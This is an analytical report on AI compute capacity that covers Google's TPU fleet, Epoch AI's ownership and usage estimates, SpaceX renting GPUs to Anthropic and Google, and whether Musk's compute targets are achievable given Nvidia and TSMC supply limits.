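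OpenAI's short-range forecast is no firmer than Musk's. In the April memo, OpenAI forecast a total in the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year, Quartz (2026) reported. It had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, so its capacity would have to grow more than fivefold in about 16 months. Abilene can supply only about 1.2 GW of that, and the other US Stargate campuses will be mostly unfinished, so nearly all of it would have to come from Microsoft, Amazon and other cloud providers.

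## Google's TPU fleet

Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But it rarely announces a single giant cluster, and none of the four largest AI data centres that Epoch AI was tracking in late November 2026 is a Google site. Unlike OpenAI and SpaceX, Google relies mainly on accelerators it designs itself, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and it spreads them over many sites. Meta also has its own chips, but makes far fewer of them.

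### The TPU generations

Google decides the overall design of each TPU. The American chip company Broadcom does the detailed physical design, orders the chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and sells them to Google. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* reports that another chip designer, MediaTek, has joined the programme for the eighth generation, ending the exclusive role Broadcom had held since 2015.

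The prices in the table are Epoch AI's median estimates of what Google pays for one chip, without networking.

| TPU | First offered | Type | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | May 2022 | General-purpose | $3,400 |
| v5e | August 2023 | Small and cheap, for inference | $2,700 |
| v5p | December 2023 | Training | $6,000 |
| v6e (Trillium) | October 2024 | Cheap, for inference | $4,100 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | November 2025 | Training and inference | $12,000 |
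| 8t | Announced April 2026 | Training | No estimate |
| 8i | Announced April 2026 | Inference | No estimate |

Google said in April that customers would get its eighth-generation TPUs later in 2026, so its working fleet is probably still mostly Ironwood and older chips.

One Ironwood is about 2.3 H100e, close to the 2.5 of a GB200. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), written by two Google staff, gives the 8t's speed as 12.6 petaFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic and states that using 4 bits doubles the throughput of the chip's main multiplying unit. That implies about 6.3 petaFLOPS in 8-bit, or 3.2 H100e. Nvidia's Rubin reaches 8.8 H100e, so a single TPU is now well behind the best Nvidia chip.

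Google's advantage is in price. An Ironwood costs $12,000, or about $5,200 per H100e. Epoch AI's price range for the GB200 is $33,000 to $42,000, or $13,000 to $16,600 per H100e. The comparison slightly favors the TPU because Nvidia's price includes some server parts, but Google still seems to pay less than half as much for the same peak speed.

### How thousands of chips become one machine

Google sells and describes TPUs in large groups. According to *From silicon to softmax* (Gupta and Krishnan, 2025), each server in an Ironwood TPU system holds four chips, and a rack of 16 servers forms a "cube" of 64. Each chip links directly to six others in a 3D torus, a three-dimensional grid whose rows loop back to their starting point, so no chip sits at an edge.

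Optical circuit switches, which redirect light between fibres, then join up to 144 cubes into a "superpod" of 9,216 chips. Each chip can read the others' memory directly, without going through the servers' ordinary processors. If a cube fails, the switches route around it and connect a spare. TPU v4 systems had at most 4,096 chips, according to Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025). The comparable figure for an Nvidia GB300 rack is 72 chips.

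A superpod has about 21,500 H100e, only 1.5% of Epoch AI's latest figure for the Colossus 2 data centre. insideHPC's *Google Launches 'Ironwood' 7th Gen TPU* (2025) gives its power as nearly 10 MW. That is only 1.1 kilowatts a chip, which probably covers little besides the chips themselves, so it isn't comparable with the IT power of a whole site.

The 8t keeps the torus and raises the superpod to 9,600 chips. Google changed the layout for the 8i because many large models now send each token to a few specialised parts of the model, which may be on any chip. In a torus of 1,024 chips, data may need 16 hops to reach the farthest chip, and the 8i's layout cuts this to seven. The distance matters little in ordinary training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours.

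Google connects its superpods with a slower network. The newest version, Virgo, can join 134,000 8t chips, or roughly 427,000 H100e. Its total bandwidth is well under one terabit a second per chip, whereas an Ironwood chip has 9.6 terabits a second of links inside its superpod. Programmers therefore have to divide the work so that most traffic stays within a superpod.

Google says its software can train one model on more than a million TPUs. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* adds that these chips can be in several data centres. A million 8t chips would be about 3.2 million H100e, more than twice the current size of Colossus 2. Google has not said that it has trained a model at that scale.

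### How Epoch AI estimates the fleet

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's fleet at about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total. TPUs account for almost 4 million of that (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million), and nearly all of the rest is Nvidia GPUs. Musk's target of 50 million H100e is about ten times Google's fleet.

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has, so Epoch AI estimates the number from Google's spending. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year, and roughly 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators. Epoch AI attributes about 90% of those sales to Google, which gives some $12 billion. As a check, it scaled up Google's estimated 2024 spending with Broadcom, $7 billion to $7.5 billion, in line with the growth in Google's total capital expenditure, and got $12 billion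 to $13 billion.

The next step is the price of a chip. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and assembly, then allows for Broadcom's profit margin:

$$\text{number of TPUs} = \frac{\text{Google's spending on TPUs}}{\text{production cost per chip} \div (1 - \text{Broadcom's margin})}$$

With a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $12,500. Epoch AI uses an average price, weighted by how many chips of each generation Broadcom was making in each quarter. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median result.

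Epoch AI bases its figures for Google's Nvidia chips on analysts' estimates of Google's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. It settled on about 8% for 2024 and 9% for most of 2025.

### Why the TPU figure is less certain than Nvidia's

Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia estimates, because Nvidia reports its AI computing revenue every quarter and has also said how many chips it shipped, so the model can be checked. Through October 2025, Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.5 million Blackwells, while Nvidia's own figures were 4 million and 3 million. The Blackwell error of about 15% is tolerable, but Google has published no total that would reveal a similar error in the TPU estimates.

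Each input to the TPU calculation is also uncertain. Broadcom's margin could be from 50% to 65%, and the estimated number of chips is 30% lower at the top of that range than at the bottom. Outside estimates of Ironwood's price run from $8,000 to $13,000, so a billion dollars buys 125,000 chips at the lower price and 77,000 at the higher one. The mix of generations is mostly informed guesswork based on conversations with industry experts, and it affects the total because an Ironwood costs about three times as much as a v6e.

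Even with an exact chip count, converting TPUs to H100e would be uncertain. Nvidia's newer GPUs share much of their design and software with the H100, but TPUs have a different internal layout, network and compiler, so the same peak speed may produce more or less useful work. Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate for training.

Epoch AI's interval accounts for uncertainty about the number of chips but not about how much work a TPU does compared with an H100, so it is too narrow as a range for Google's useful capacity.

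The estimates for Google and xAI also differ in which chips they include. The TPU estimate covers all the chips Broadcom has made, some of which may not be in a data centre yet. For xAI, Epoch AI mostly counted chips in working data centres, and estimated a total of about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Google's fleet was nine times as large on these figures, which somewhat overstates the gap. But even the low end of the TPU range is more than five times xAI's total, so there is little doubt that Google was ahead at that date.

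### Total capacity and the largest site

The company with the largest data centre does not necessarily own the most compute. Colossus 2 was the largest site on Epoch AI's list in late November 2026, but it had less than a third as many H100e as Google had owned across all its sites eleven months earlier.

Google's absence from the top of that list may be partly due to missing data, since the list is far from complete. Google can also add capacity by building many smaller campuses, none of which would top a ranking. Ten campuses of 300 MW hold as much hardware as one of 3 GW, and may be easier to connect to local grids.

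A single large site is most useful for training one very large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. That advantage shrinks if Google's methods for training across several data centres work as well as it says. Having a single site hardly matters for inference, since different sites can serve different users. Musk's claims to the "first gigawatt" cluster are therefore weak evidence of whether SpaceX is catching up with Google.

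Epoch AI notes that Google's fleet serves Search, advertising and outside cloud customers as well as Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Google's total is therefore an imperfect measure of the compute it uses for AI development.

### Google's growth plans

Alphabet, Google's parent company, gives investors its growth plans in dollars. In July 2026 it raised its forecast for the year's capital expenditure to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). About 60% is for servers and the rest for data centres and networking. Epoch AI put the 2025 total at $91 billion to $93 billion, so spending will roughly double. Alphabet expects another significant increase in 2027.

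Alphabet is keeping up with its spending plan so far. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that the company spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier. To meet the plan, it has to spend even more in the fourth quarter, another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December.

Alphabet has also committed to much more spending beyond 2026. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that have yet to begin. The first figure includes video rights as well as chips, servers and electricity, so it can't be converted into compute. But commitments this large make it unlikely that Google intends to slow its build-out soon.

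Alphabet's spending plans are harder to assess than Musk's compute targets. If Alphabet spends $200 billion in 2026, it will have carried out its plan even if chip prices rise and the money buys less compute than it expected.

### Selling TPUs to other companies

Until recently, outside firms could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's cloud. Google now sells complete TPU systems for customers to install in their own data centres, and began recording revenue from them in the second quarter of 2026, Converge Digest reported. Thomas Kurian, head of Google Cloud, said in October that it had more than 100 significant TPU customers. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026) also mentions deals to offer TPU systems through Oracle and Crux AI, an AI infrastructure provider. Crux AI is a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake,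 and its contract with Google is worth $16.8 billion.

Anthropic is the best-known outside user of TPUs. It was training and running its Claude models on them in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and it gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon. In April 2026, Epoch AI wrote that Anthropic also planned to buy a large number of TPUs from Broadcom that year, so it would own some TPUs and rent others.

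Alphabet's management expected only a small part of the revenue from TPU sales to arrive in 2026 and much more in 2027, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary and transcript of the company's July earnings call. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The company hasn't given a reason, but TPU systems awaiting delivery would be an obvious one.

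These sales also mean that counting all TPU production as Google's own capacity will overestimate its fleet from 2026 on, because a growing share of the chips belongs to others. Epoch AI credited every TPU made up to the end of 2025 to Google, which was reasonable while Google kept them all.

### Why Google still rents GPUs from SpaceX

Google rents capacity because it is short of it now, and the data centres it is paying for take time to build. In July, Alphabet called outside capacity a temporary bridge while it expanded its own, and acknowledged that this capacity costs more and would reduce third-quarter profit margins. Asked about SpaceX on the call, management said Google needed the extra capacity for large customers and expected a good long-term return.

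The shortage affects cloud customers in particular because Google allocates compute first to developing its most advanced AI, and Search, YouTube and the cloud business share the rest. Yet Google Cloud had a $514 billion backlog of signed contracts in July, and expected to turn just over half of it into revenue within two years. Turning those customers away could cost Google more than renting compute at high prices for a few quarters.

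More TPUs would not entirely solve the problem either, because Nvidia chips are still the most popular choice among companies that rent AI hardware, and moving software written for them to other chips can take work. Google Cloud announced in April that it would offer Nvidia's Vera Rubin alongside its own new chips because customers' needs differ. Epoch AI also cites an industry analyst who believes a TPU shortage has forced Google to buy large numbers of Nvidia GPUs.

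Google sells TPU systems while renting GPUs from SpaceX. A TPU system in a customer's building uses the customer's space and electricity, while the GPUs from SpaceX come with both. Google is therefore probably short of powered buildings as well as chips, which makes SpaceX's speed of construction valuable even to a company with a much larger fleet.

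## Comparing the fleets: who owns, rents and uses the compute

Which company ranks first depends on whether one counts its largest site, the chips it owns or the chips it uses for its own AI work. SpaceX has the largest AI data centre, and Google owns the most compute. OpenAI owns hardly any chips, but at the end of 2025 it probably had the most compute for its own AI work of any developer.

All figures in the table are in H100e and come from Epoch AI. The usage estimates are from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which lists SpaceX's AI business as SpaceXAI.

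| Company | Largest site it owns or mainly uses, late November 2026 | Chips owned, end of 2025 | Used by its AI developers, December 2025 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,019,000 (Abilene, owned by Oracle) | Very few | 1,743,000 (1,251,000–2,185,000) |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | About 310,000 (Pryor, as of May 2026) | About 5 million | 1,583,000 (1,008,000–2,549,000) |
| Anthropic | 818,000 (New Carlisle, owned by Amazon) | Very few | 1,190,000 (842,000–1,717,000) |
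| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | 770,000 (Prometheus) | About 2.3 million | 996,000 (606,000–1,638,000) |
| SpaceX (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) | About 550,000 | 615,000 (551,000–700,000) |

SpaceX ranks first for its largest site and last for compute used, partly because the figures are from different dates. At the end of 2025, Colossus 2 had only 278,000 H100e, while the largest site, New Carlisle, had about 470,000. xAI didn't lead on any of the three measures at that time.

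The largest site also changes often. Epoch AI finds that the record size has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each held the record. In mid-2026 Epoch AI projected that a Google site called Goodnight would have 2 million H100e in October 2027, more than the 1.8 million it has projected for Colossus 2. Even the largest site, Colossus 2, has only about 8% of the IT power of the 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks.

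### Owners and users

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the company that controls them, without strict legal or accounting criteria. Chips that a developer rents from a cloud company count as the cloud company's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers the compute a developer has for research, training and inference, whoever owns it. The first dataset therefore counts the chips at New Carlisle as Amazon's and the second counts them as Anthropic's, so adding the two datasets would count those chips twice.

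Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. xAI owned about 3%, but among the major companies that mainly develop AI, it was the only one that owned most of the compute it used.

Google and Meta own far more compute than their AI developers use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta needs a large share of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see. On the median estimates, Google DeepMind used about a third of the compute Google owned, and Meta Superintelligence Labs used a little over 40% of what Meta owned. xAI used slightly more than its two Colossus sites contained, because it reportedly also had smaller data centres in Portland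 and Georgia.

Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates their compute from power capacity, spending and its own estimates of large sites. OpenAI is the easiest to estimate because it has published its power capacity for three consecutive years. Its lead over Google DeepMind is still uncertain, since DeepMind's range runs from well below OpenAI's median to well above it. xAI's low position is more certain because the top of its range is below the bottom of Anthropic's, though Meta could have been about level with xAI if Meta's true figure was near the low end of its range.

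The estimates leave out the compute that Microsoft and other cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, including it could change those two developers' figures by 10 to 25%. It would also put xAI further behind them.

This ranking is almost a year old, and every company in it has been buying more compute since. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes Anthropic's rush to meet unexpected demand for its coding and office tools. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, about twice what SpaceX expects to have in total, including the capacity its tenants use.

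### SpaceX becomes a landlord

Counting the chips xAI owned instead of the chips it used made little difference in December 2025. The distinction began to matter in May 2026, when SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic.

The reason was partly technical. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Data took too long to travel between the sites, and the chips didn't match. A tenant that runs the site on its own can avoid most of these problems.

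Renting out compute soon became a business for SpaceX. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that Musk was reluctant at first, but that by the summer SpaceX was discussing a lease with Microsoft. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on 18 November that the company would lease from SpaceX if capacity were available, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft CEO Nadella Says SpaceX Lease Depends on Available Capacity* (2026). In IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026), Musk says that Anthropic could want another 10 GW, as much as SpaceX plans to add in all of 2027. Nobody has announced a contract for any of this capacity.

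SpaceX's own developers now compete with its tenants for the same chips. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that Musk has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, an image and video generator, and told engineers he may fire them for wasting GPUs.

### The Anthropic and Google contracts

Under the original terms, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. These terms appear in SpaceX's prospectus, in a passage reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) puts the total at nearly $45 billion over three years.

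The two companies have since replaced those terms with a much larger deal. Anthropic disclosed in a US securities filing that the agreements, signed and amended between May and October, could cost it up to $120.5 billion through 2029. It expects to receive all the capacity in December 2026 and then pay about $3.1 billion a month, according to *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. The right to cancel on 90 days' notice now begins only after an initial fixed period.

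The fixed periods end in January and March 2027, according to an article on another Chinese site, 凤凰网's *Anthropic要跑？* (2026). If neither side can give notice before then, the agreements could end between April and June 2027 at the earliest. Posts on X on 11 November, supposedly from a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts, claimed that Anthropic would not continue past mid-2027. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this. Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to have the compute back but expected the opposite to happen.

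SpaceX disclosed the Google contract on 5 June. Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion in total, for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and supporting equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026). Google could have cancelled if SpaceX had failed to provide the chips by 30 September, after a month's grace, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Kowalski's *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (2026) notes that Google can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. Musk is so far the only source for the claim that Google wants more capacity, which Popa's *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power* (2026) reported on 29 November.

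SpaceX doesn't publish how much of its fleet Google and Anthropic rent, but their payments allow a rough estimate. Google pays about $8,400 a month per GPU. At that rate, Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month would rent about 370,000 GPUs. Together the two companies would have 480,000, or about 1.2 million H100e if all of them were Blackwells. The real number could be quite different, because Anthropic also rents the older chips at Colossus 1 and may have negotiated a different price.

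Subtracting 1.2 million from the 1.7 million H100e that Epoch AI saw in Memphis in late November leaves half a million, less than xAI used in December 2025. This probably understates what was left, since some of Anthropic's capacity was due only in December, when SpaceX also expected to have more chips. If SpaceX finishes the year with 2.5 GW, it would keep about 1.5 million H100e. Still, it's quite possible that SpaceX's fleet tripled in a year while the compute used for Grok hardly grew.

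### Do rented-out chips count towards xAI's targets?

Musk announced the 50 million and "everyone else combined" targets before the company had these tenants, so he had little reason to say whether rented-out chips would count toward them.

If ownership is what matters, all of SpaceX's chips count, including those it rents out. Musk's July 2025 wording fits this reading fairly well, since he spoke of compute being "online" and didn't mention who would use it. SpaceX also includes rented-out chips in its nameplate compute. People usually count the fleets of Amazon and Microsoft the same way, although cloud customers use much of what those companies own. Once the fixed rental periods end, SpaceX can take its chips back on 90 days' notice.

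The argument for counting only the compute xAI uses is that a chip training Claude does not contribute to Grok. This reading fits the December 2025 post better, because Musk was replying to praise of xAI as a team to join, and researchers deciding where to work care about how much compute the team can use.

SpaceX has reached a little over 3% of its 50 million H100e target counting the compute it owns, but perhaps 1% counting the compute it uses. Ownership is the more practical test for that target because the company publishes its total every quarter and outsiders can check much of it from satellite images. Use would better indicate whether SpaceX can keep up with OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but current estimates are mostly guesswork.

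"Owned" is also becoming a loose term. On 1 December 2026 SpaceX signed a lease with an entity managed by an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo. The entity will buy up to $51.3 billion of GPU systems and related equipment and rent them to SpaceX (Second Order by TKN (2026), in *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs*). If SpaceX rents some of those chips to Anthropic, one company will own them, another will control them and a third will use them. Epoch AI's informal definition would probably still assign them to SpaceX. That seems right for judging Musk's targets, because he promised compute, and a strict legal test would exclude chips that SpaceX had installed and powered.

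### Testing "more than everyone else combined"

For Musk's December 2025 claim to hold, xAI would need more than half of the world's AI compute, whether compute is counted by owner or by user. Companies had bought 20.2 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis. It allows three months for installation, so it treats those chips as operating by 31 March 2026. xAI owned about 550,000 of these H100e. Everyone else therefore had about 36 times as much compute as xAI when Musk posted, counting chips not yet installed.

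In *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, Emberson fitted a trend to quarterly chip sales and found that total capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI's November 2026 figure for the latest year was lower, at 2.6.

From 31 March 2026 to Musk's deadline of 24 December 2030 is 4.73 years. If the world's stock multiplies by *g* each year, SpaceX needs

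$$\text{H100e needed} > \frac{20.2\text{ million} \times g^{4.73}}{2}$$

| World growth per year | World stock at the deadline | SpaceX needs more than | Compared with 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times (average since 2022) | 5.8 billion | 2.9 billion | 58 times |
| 2.6 times (latest year) | 1.9 billion | 930 million | 19 times |
| 2 times (a marked slowdown) | 540 million | 270 million | 5 times |
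| 1.4 times (break-even) | 100 million | 50 million | Equal |

At the latest growth rate, the world's total compute will pass the fixed target of fifty million in early 2027, but the amount needed to beat everyone else will keep rising until the deadline.

50 million H100e would be enough only if the world's stock grew by no more than about 40% a year, with SpaceX accounting for more than half of that growth. Everyone else's stock would grow 2.6-fold in nearly five years, from about 19 million to 50 million. The world's stock grew by the same factor in the latest year alone.

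The top two rows are probably too high. With Rubin chips, 1.9 billion H100e would need around 700 GW of IT power, close to the peak electricity demand of the United States. Later chips will be more efficient, but Epoch AI also notes that AI capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year and that its rapid growth may not continue after 2026. A slowdown would make Musk's claim easier to meet only if it didn't affect SpaceX, which buys its chips from the same suppliers as everyone else. Even if the world's stock of compute only doubles each year, he would need more than five times his original target.

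"Everyone else" could more generously mean the other leading AI developers. The four in the table above together used about 5.5 million H100e in December 2025, nine times as much as xAI. Fifty million H100e would exceed their combined total at the end of 2030 if that total grew by less than 55% a year. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so the claim is hard to believe on this reading too.

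Unless growth nearly stops, most of the AI chips in use in 2030 haven't been made yet, so SpaceX would have to obtain roughly half of all the compute sold between now and then. The investment bank Nomura expects 20 to 40% of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks to go to Musk in 2027, 凤凰网 reports. Nvidia supplies a little over 60% of the world's AI compute. If Nvidia sold only these racks, SpaceX would get between an eighth and a quarter of the new compute that year. That would be an unusually large share for one buyer, but at most about half of what Musk's claim requires.

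## Testing the target against chip supply

SpaceX plans to buy all the chips for its 2027 expansion from Nvidia, which already has more orders than it can fill. On its August earnings call (*Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026), Nvidia said its customers' forecasts implied that its sales would roughly double in the next fiscal year. It forecast growth of only about 70% because it couldn't get enough supply, and it expected the shortage to last at least until that year ends in January 2028. Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia raised the forecast to about 75% in November. That still leaves about $100 billion of demand unmet, so SpaceX can get its chips only if Nvidia puts it ahead of other customers.

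### How many Rubins make 10 GW

At Rubin's lower power setting, each GPU needs about 3.1 kilowatts, including its share of the server and switches, so 10 GW of nameplate compute is about 3.2 million GPUs. Nvidia expects the first 4.25 GW of OpenAI's Ohio campus to hold about 1.5 million GPUs, or 2.8 kilowatts each. At that rate, 10 GW would hold a similar number, about 3.5 million.

The number of Rubins could be as low as 2.7 million if SpaceX runs the chips at their higher power setting, or as high as 4 million if it packs them as densely as Nvidia's planning figure allows. The Decoder's estimate of over two million was for the smaller target Musk gave in August. To install 3.2 to 3.5 million Rubins in 2027, SpaceX would have to add 270,000 to 290,000 every month. It had about 800,000 GPUs of all kinds in Memphis in late November 2026.

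### Wafers

TSMC, which also manufactures Google's TPUs, makes Rubin's processors on silicon wafers, discs 30 centimetres across. It uses its 3-nanometre production lines for this, so output depends on how many of those lines it has, and new ones take years to build.

*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC was short of capacity on its 3-nanometre and newer 2-nanometre lines. Nvidia and Apple had the largest allocations, and Amazon's chip-design unit was getting more 3-nanometre capacity for its own accelerators. TSMC doesn't report its 3-nanometre output in wafers, so the number of Rubin chips the lines could produce is hard to estimate. But with the lines full, extra wafers for SpaceX would have to come out of another customer's allocation.

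### Advanced packaging

TSMC also controls most of the next step, a process called CoWoS that mounts the processors and their memory side by side on a layer of silicon wiring. Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), relaying the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes, estimates TSMC's CoWoS capacity at a little over 30,000 wafers a month in 2024, 70,000 in 2025 and more than 130,000 by the end of 2026, compared with an original plan of 110,000. The target for 2027 is about 200,000. Equipment suppliers consider that low, and some in the market expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts capacity at 260,000 in 2028.

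If capacity grows steadily between those year-end figures, TSMC will package 65 to 95% more wafers in 2027 than in 2026. Nvidia's forecast of 75% revenue growth is within that range. But the investment bank Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share of CoWoS to fall in 2027 as AMD's rises (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

SpaceX's order would be large but not physically impossible. If 10 to 15 Rubins fit on a wafer, 3.2 to 3.5 million would take 210,000 to 350,000 wafers. TSMC should package about 2 to 2.3 million wafers for all its customers in 2027, so SpaceX would need 9 to 18% of the total.

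TSMC has little time left to add capacity for 2027. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, so machines ordered in December 2026 would come between July and September at the earliest. They would then have to be installed, and the chips they packaged put into racks and delivered to a data centre, before the end of the year. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) quotes TSMC's chief executive describing CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" in July. TSMC's outside packaging partners are expanding too, and some chip designers are turning to two of its competitors, Amkor and UMC. By October TSMC was considering a 20% price increase, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

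### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed right next to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Each Rubin has 288 gigabytes, so 10 GW of them would need nearly a billion gigabytes.

The evidence of a memory shortage comes mainly from prices. Nvidia said in August that memory had become more expensive than it had expected and that prices would rise further in 2027. It warned that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, would fall from 75% to 71–72% by the end of the fiscal year. It attributed much of the scarcity to the AI build-out and said it was working with all three suppliers to expand production. High prices don't show how many Rubins the memory makers can supply with memory, but a company with Nvidia's bargaining power probably wouldn't accept lower margins if it could easily buy elsewhere.

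Nvidia has at least secured high priority with its suppliers. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's forecast margins imply production costs of about $200 billion in the next fiscal year, so the commitments cover nearly two years of supplies at that rate. Some of the agreements run to the end of the decade.

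### Finished racks

Server manufacturers assemble the chips into racks of 72 GPUs, with processors, switches and liquid cooling. A shortage of any one of these parts stops racks from shipping. 10 GW would require about 44,000 to 49,000 racks, or around 4,000 a month.

Nvidia has not published shipment counts or average prices for Rubin racks (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), but revenue allows a rough estimate. Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nvidia expects to earn $40 billion for each gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, so $20 billion corresponds to about half a gigawatt, or 160,000 to 180,000 GPUs. SpaceX would need about five times that many every quarter in 2027.

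A new product's first quarter is a poor guide to its second year, and the Rubin ramp has gone well. Nvidia calls it the fastest in its history, and hyperscalers got Rubin racks into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell took. Nvidia named CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius as running the first racks, but not SpaceX.

SpaceX may not use the standard rack. Musk said in August that the company was designing a simpler, cheaper one for use on the ground and in orbit, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceX's Q2 takeaways*. A simpler rack might be quicker to build in large numbers, but SpaceX would have to test the new design and find manufacturers in the same year that it wants tens of thousands of racks.

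### SpaceX's share of Nvidia's sales

Nvidia's next fiscal year runs from February 2027 to January 2028, so it nearly matches the calendar year of Musk's target. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026 and forecasts $130 billion for the current quarter. Including the two earlier quarters, its revenue this fiscal year should be about $424 billion. Growth of 75% would take that to $741 billion next fiscal year.

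SpaceX's share depends mostly on what it pays Nvidia per gigawatt. Cape Fear Advisors estimated in October that SpaceX's chip purchases in 2027 would equal 29% to 58% of Nvidia's revenue run rate. If the run rate was four times the latest quarterly revenue at the time, those purchases would total $112 billion to $223 billion. The table compares those amounts with what Nvidia says it earns per gigawatt.

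| Basis for the price | Nvidia revenue per GW | SpaceX's bill for 10 GW | Share of $741 billion | Left for other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Fear Advisors, low end | About $11 billion | $112 billion | 15% | $629 billion |
| Cape Fear Advisors, high end | About $22 billion | $223 billion | 30% | $518 billion |
| Nvidia's figure for Blackwell | $25 billion | $250 billion | 34% | $491 billion |
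| Nvidia's figure for Vera Rubin | $40 billion | $400 billion | 54% | $341 billion |

Cape Fear Advisors' range is out of date in two ways that partly offset each other. Nvidia's revenue is growing quickly, so the same spending will be a smaller share of it in 2027. But the estimate is based on SpaceX's own costs per gigawatt, which are mostly for Blackwell systems. Rubin systems cost far more per gigawatt, and Nvidia is raising its prices again from February 2027.

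The full Rubin price probably overstates what SpaceX would pay. Nvidia's $40 billion includes networking, ordinary processors and a separate inference chip that SpaceX may not want. Some of the 10 GW could also be GB300s, especially early in the year. A fair estimate is therefore 34 to 54% of Nvidia's revenue.

Even that assumes SpaceX can use chips Nvidia sells as late as December. With Epoch AI's usual three-month allowance for installation, SpaceX would need chips sold from about October 2026 to September 2027. If Nvidia's revenue grows at a steady quarterly rate, it will total about $650 billion over those twelve months, and SpaceX's share would be 39 to 62%.

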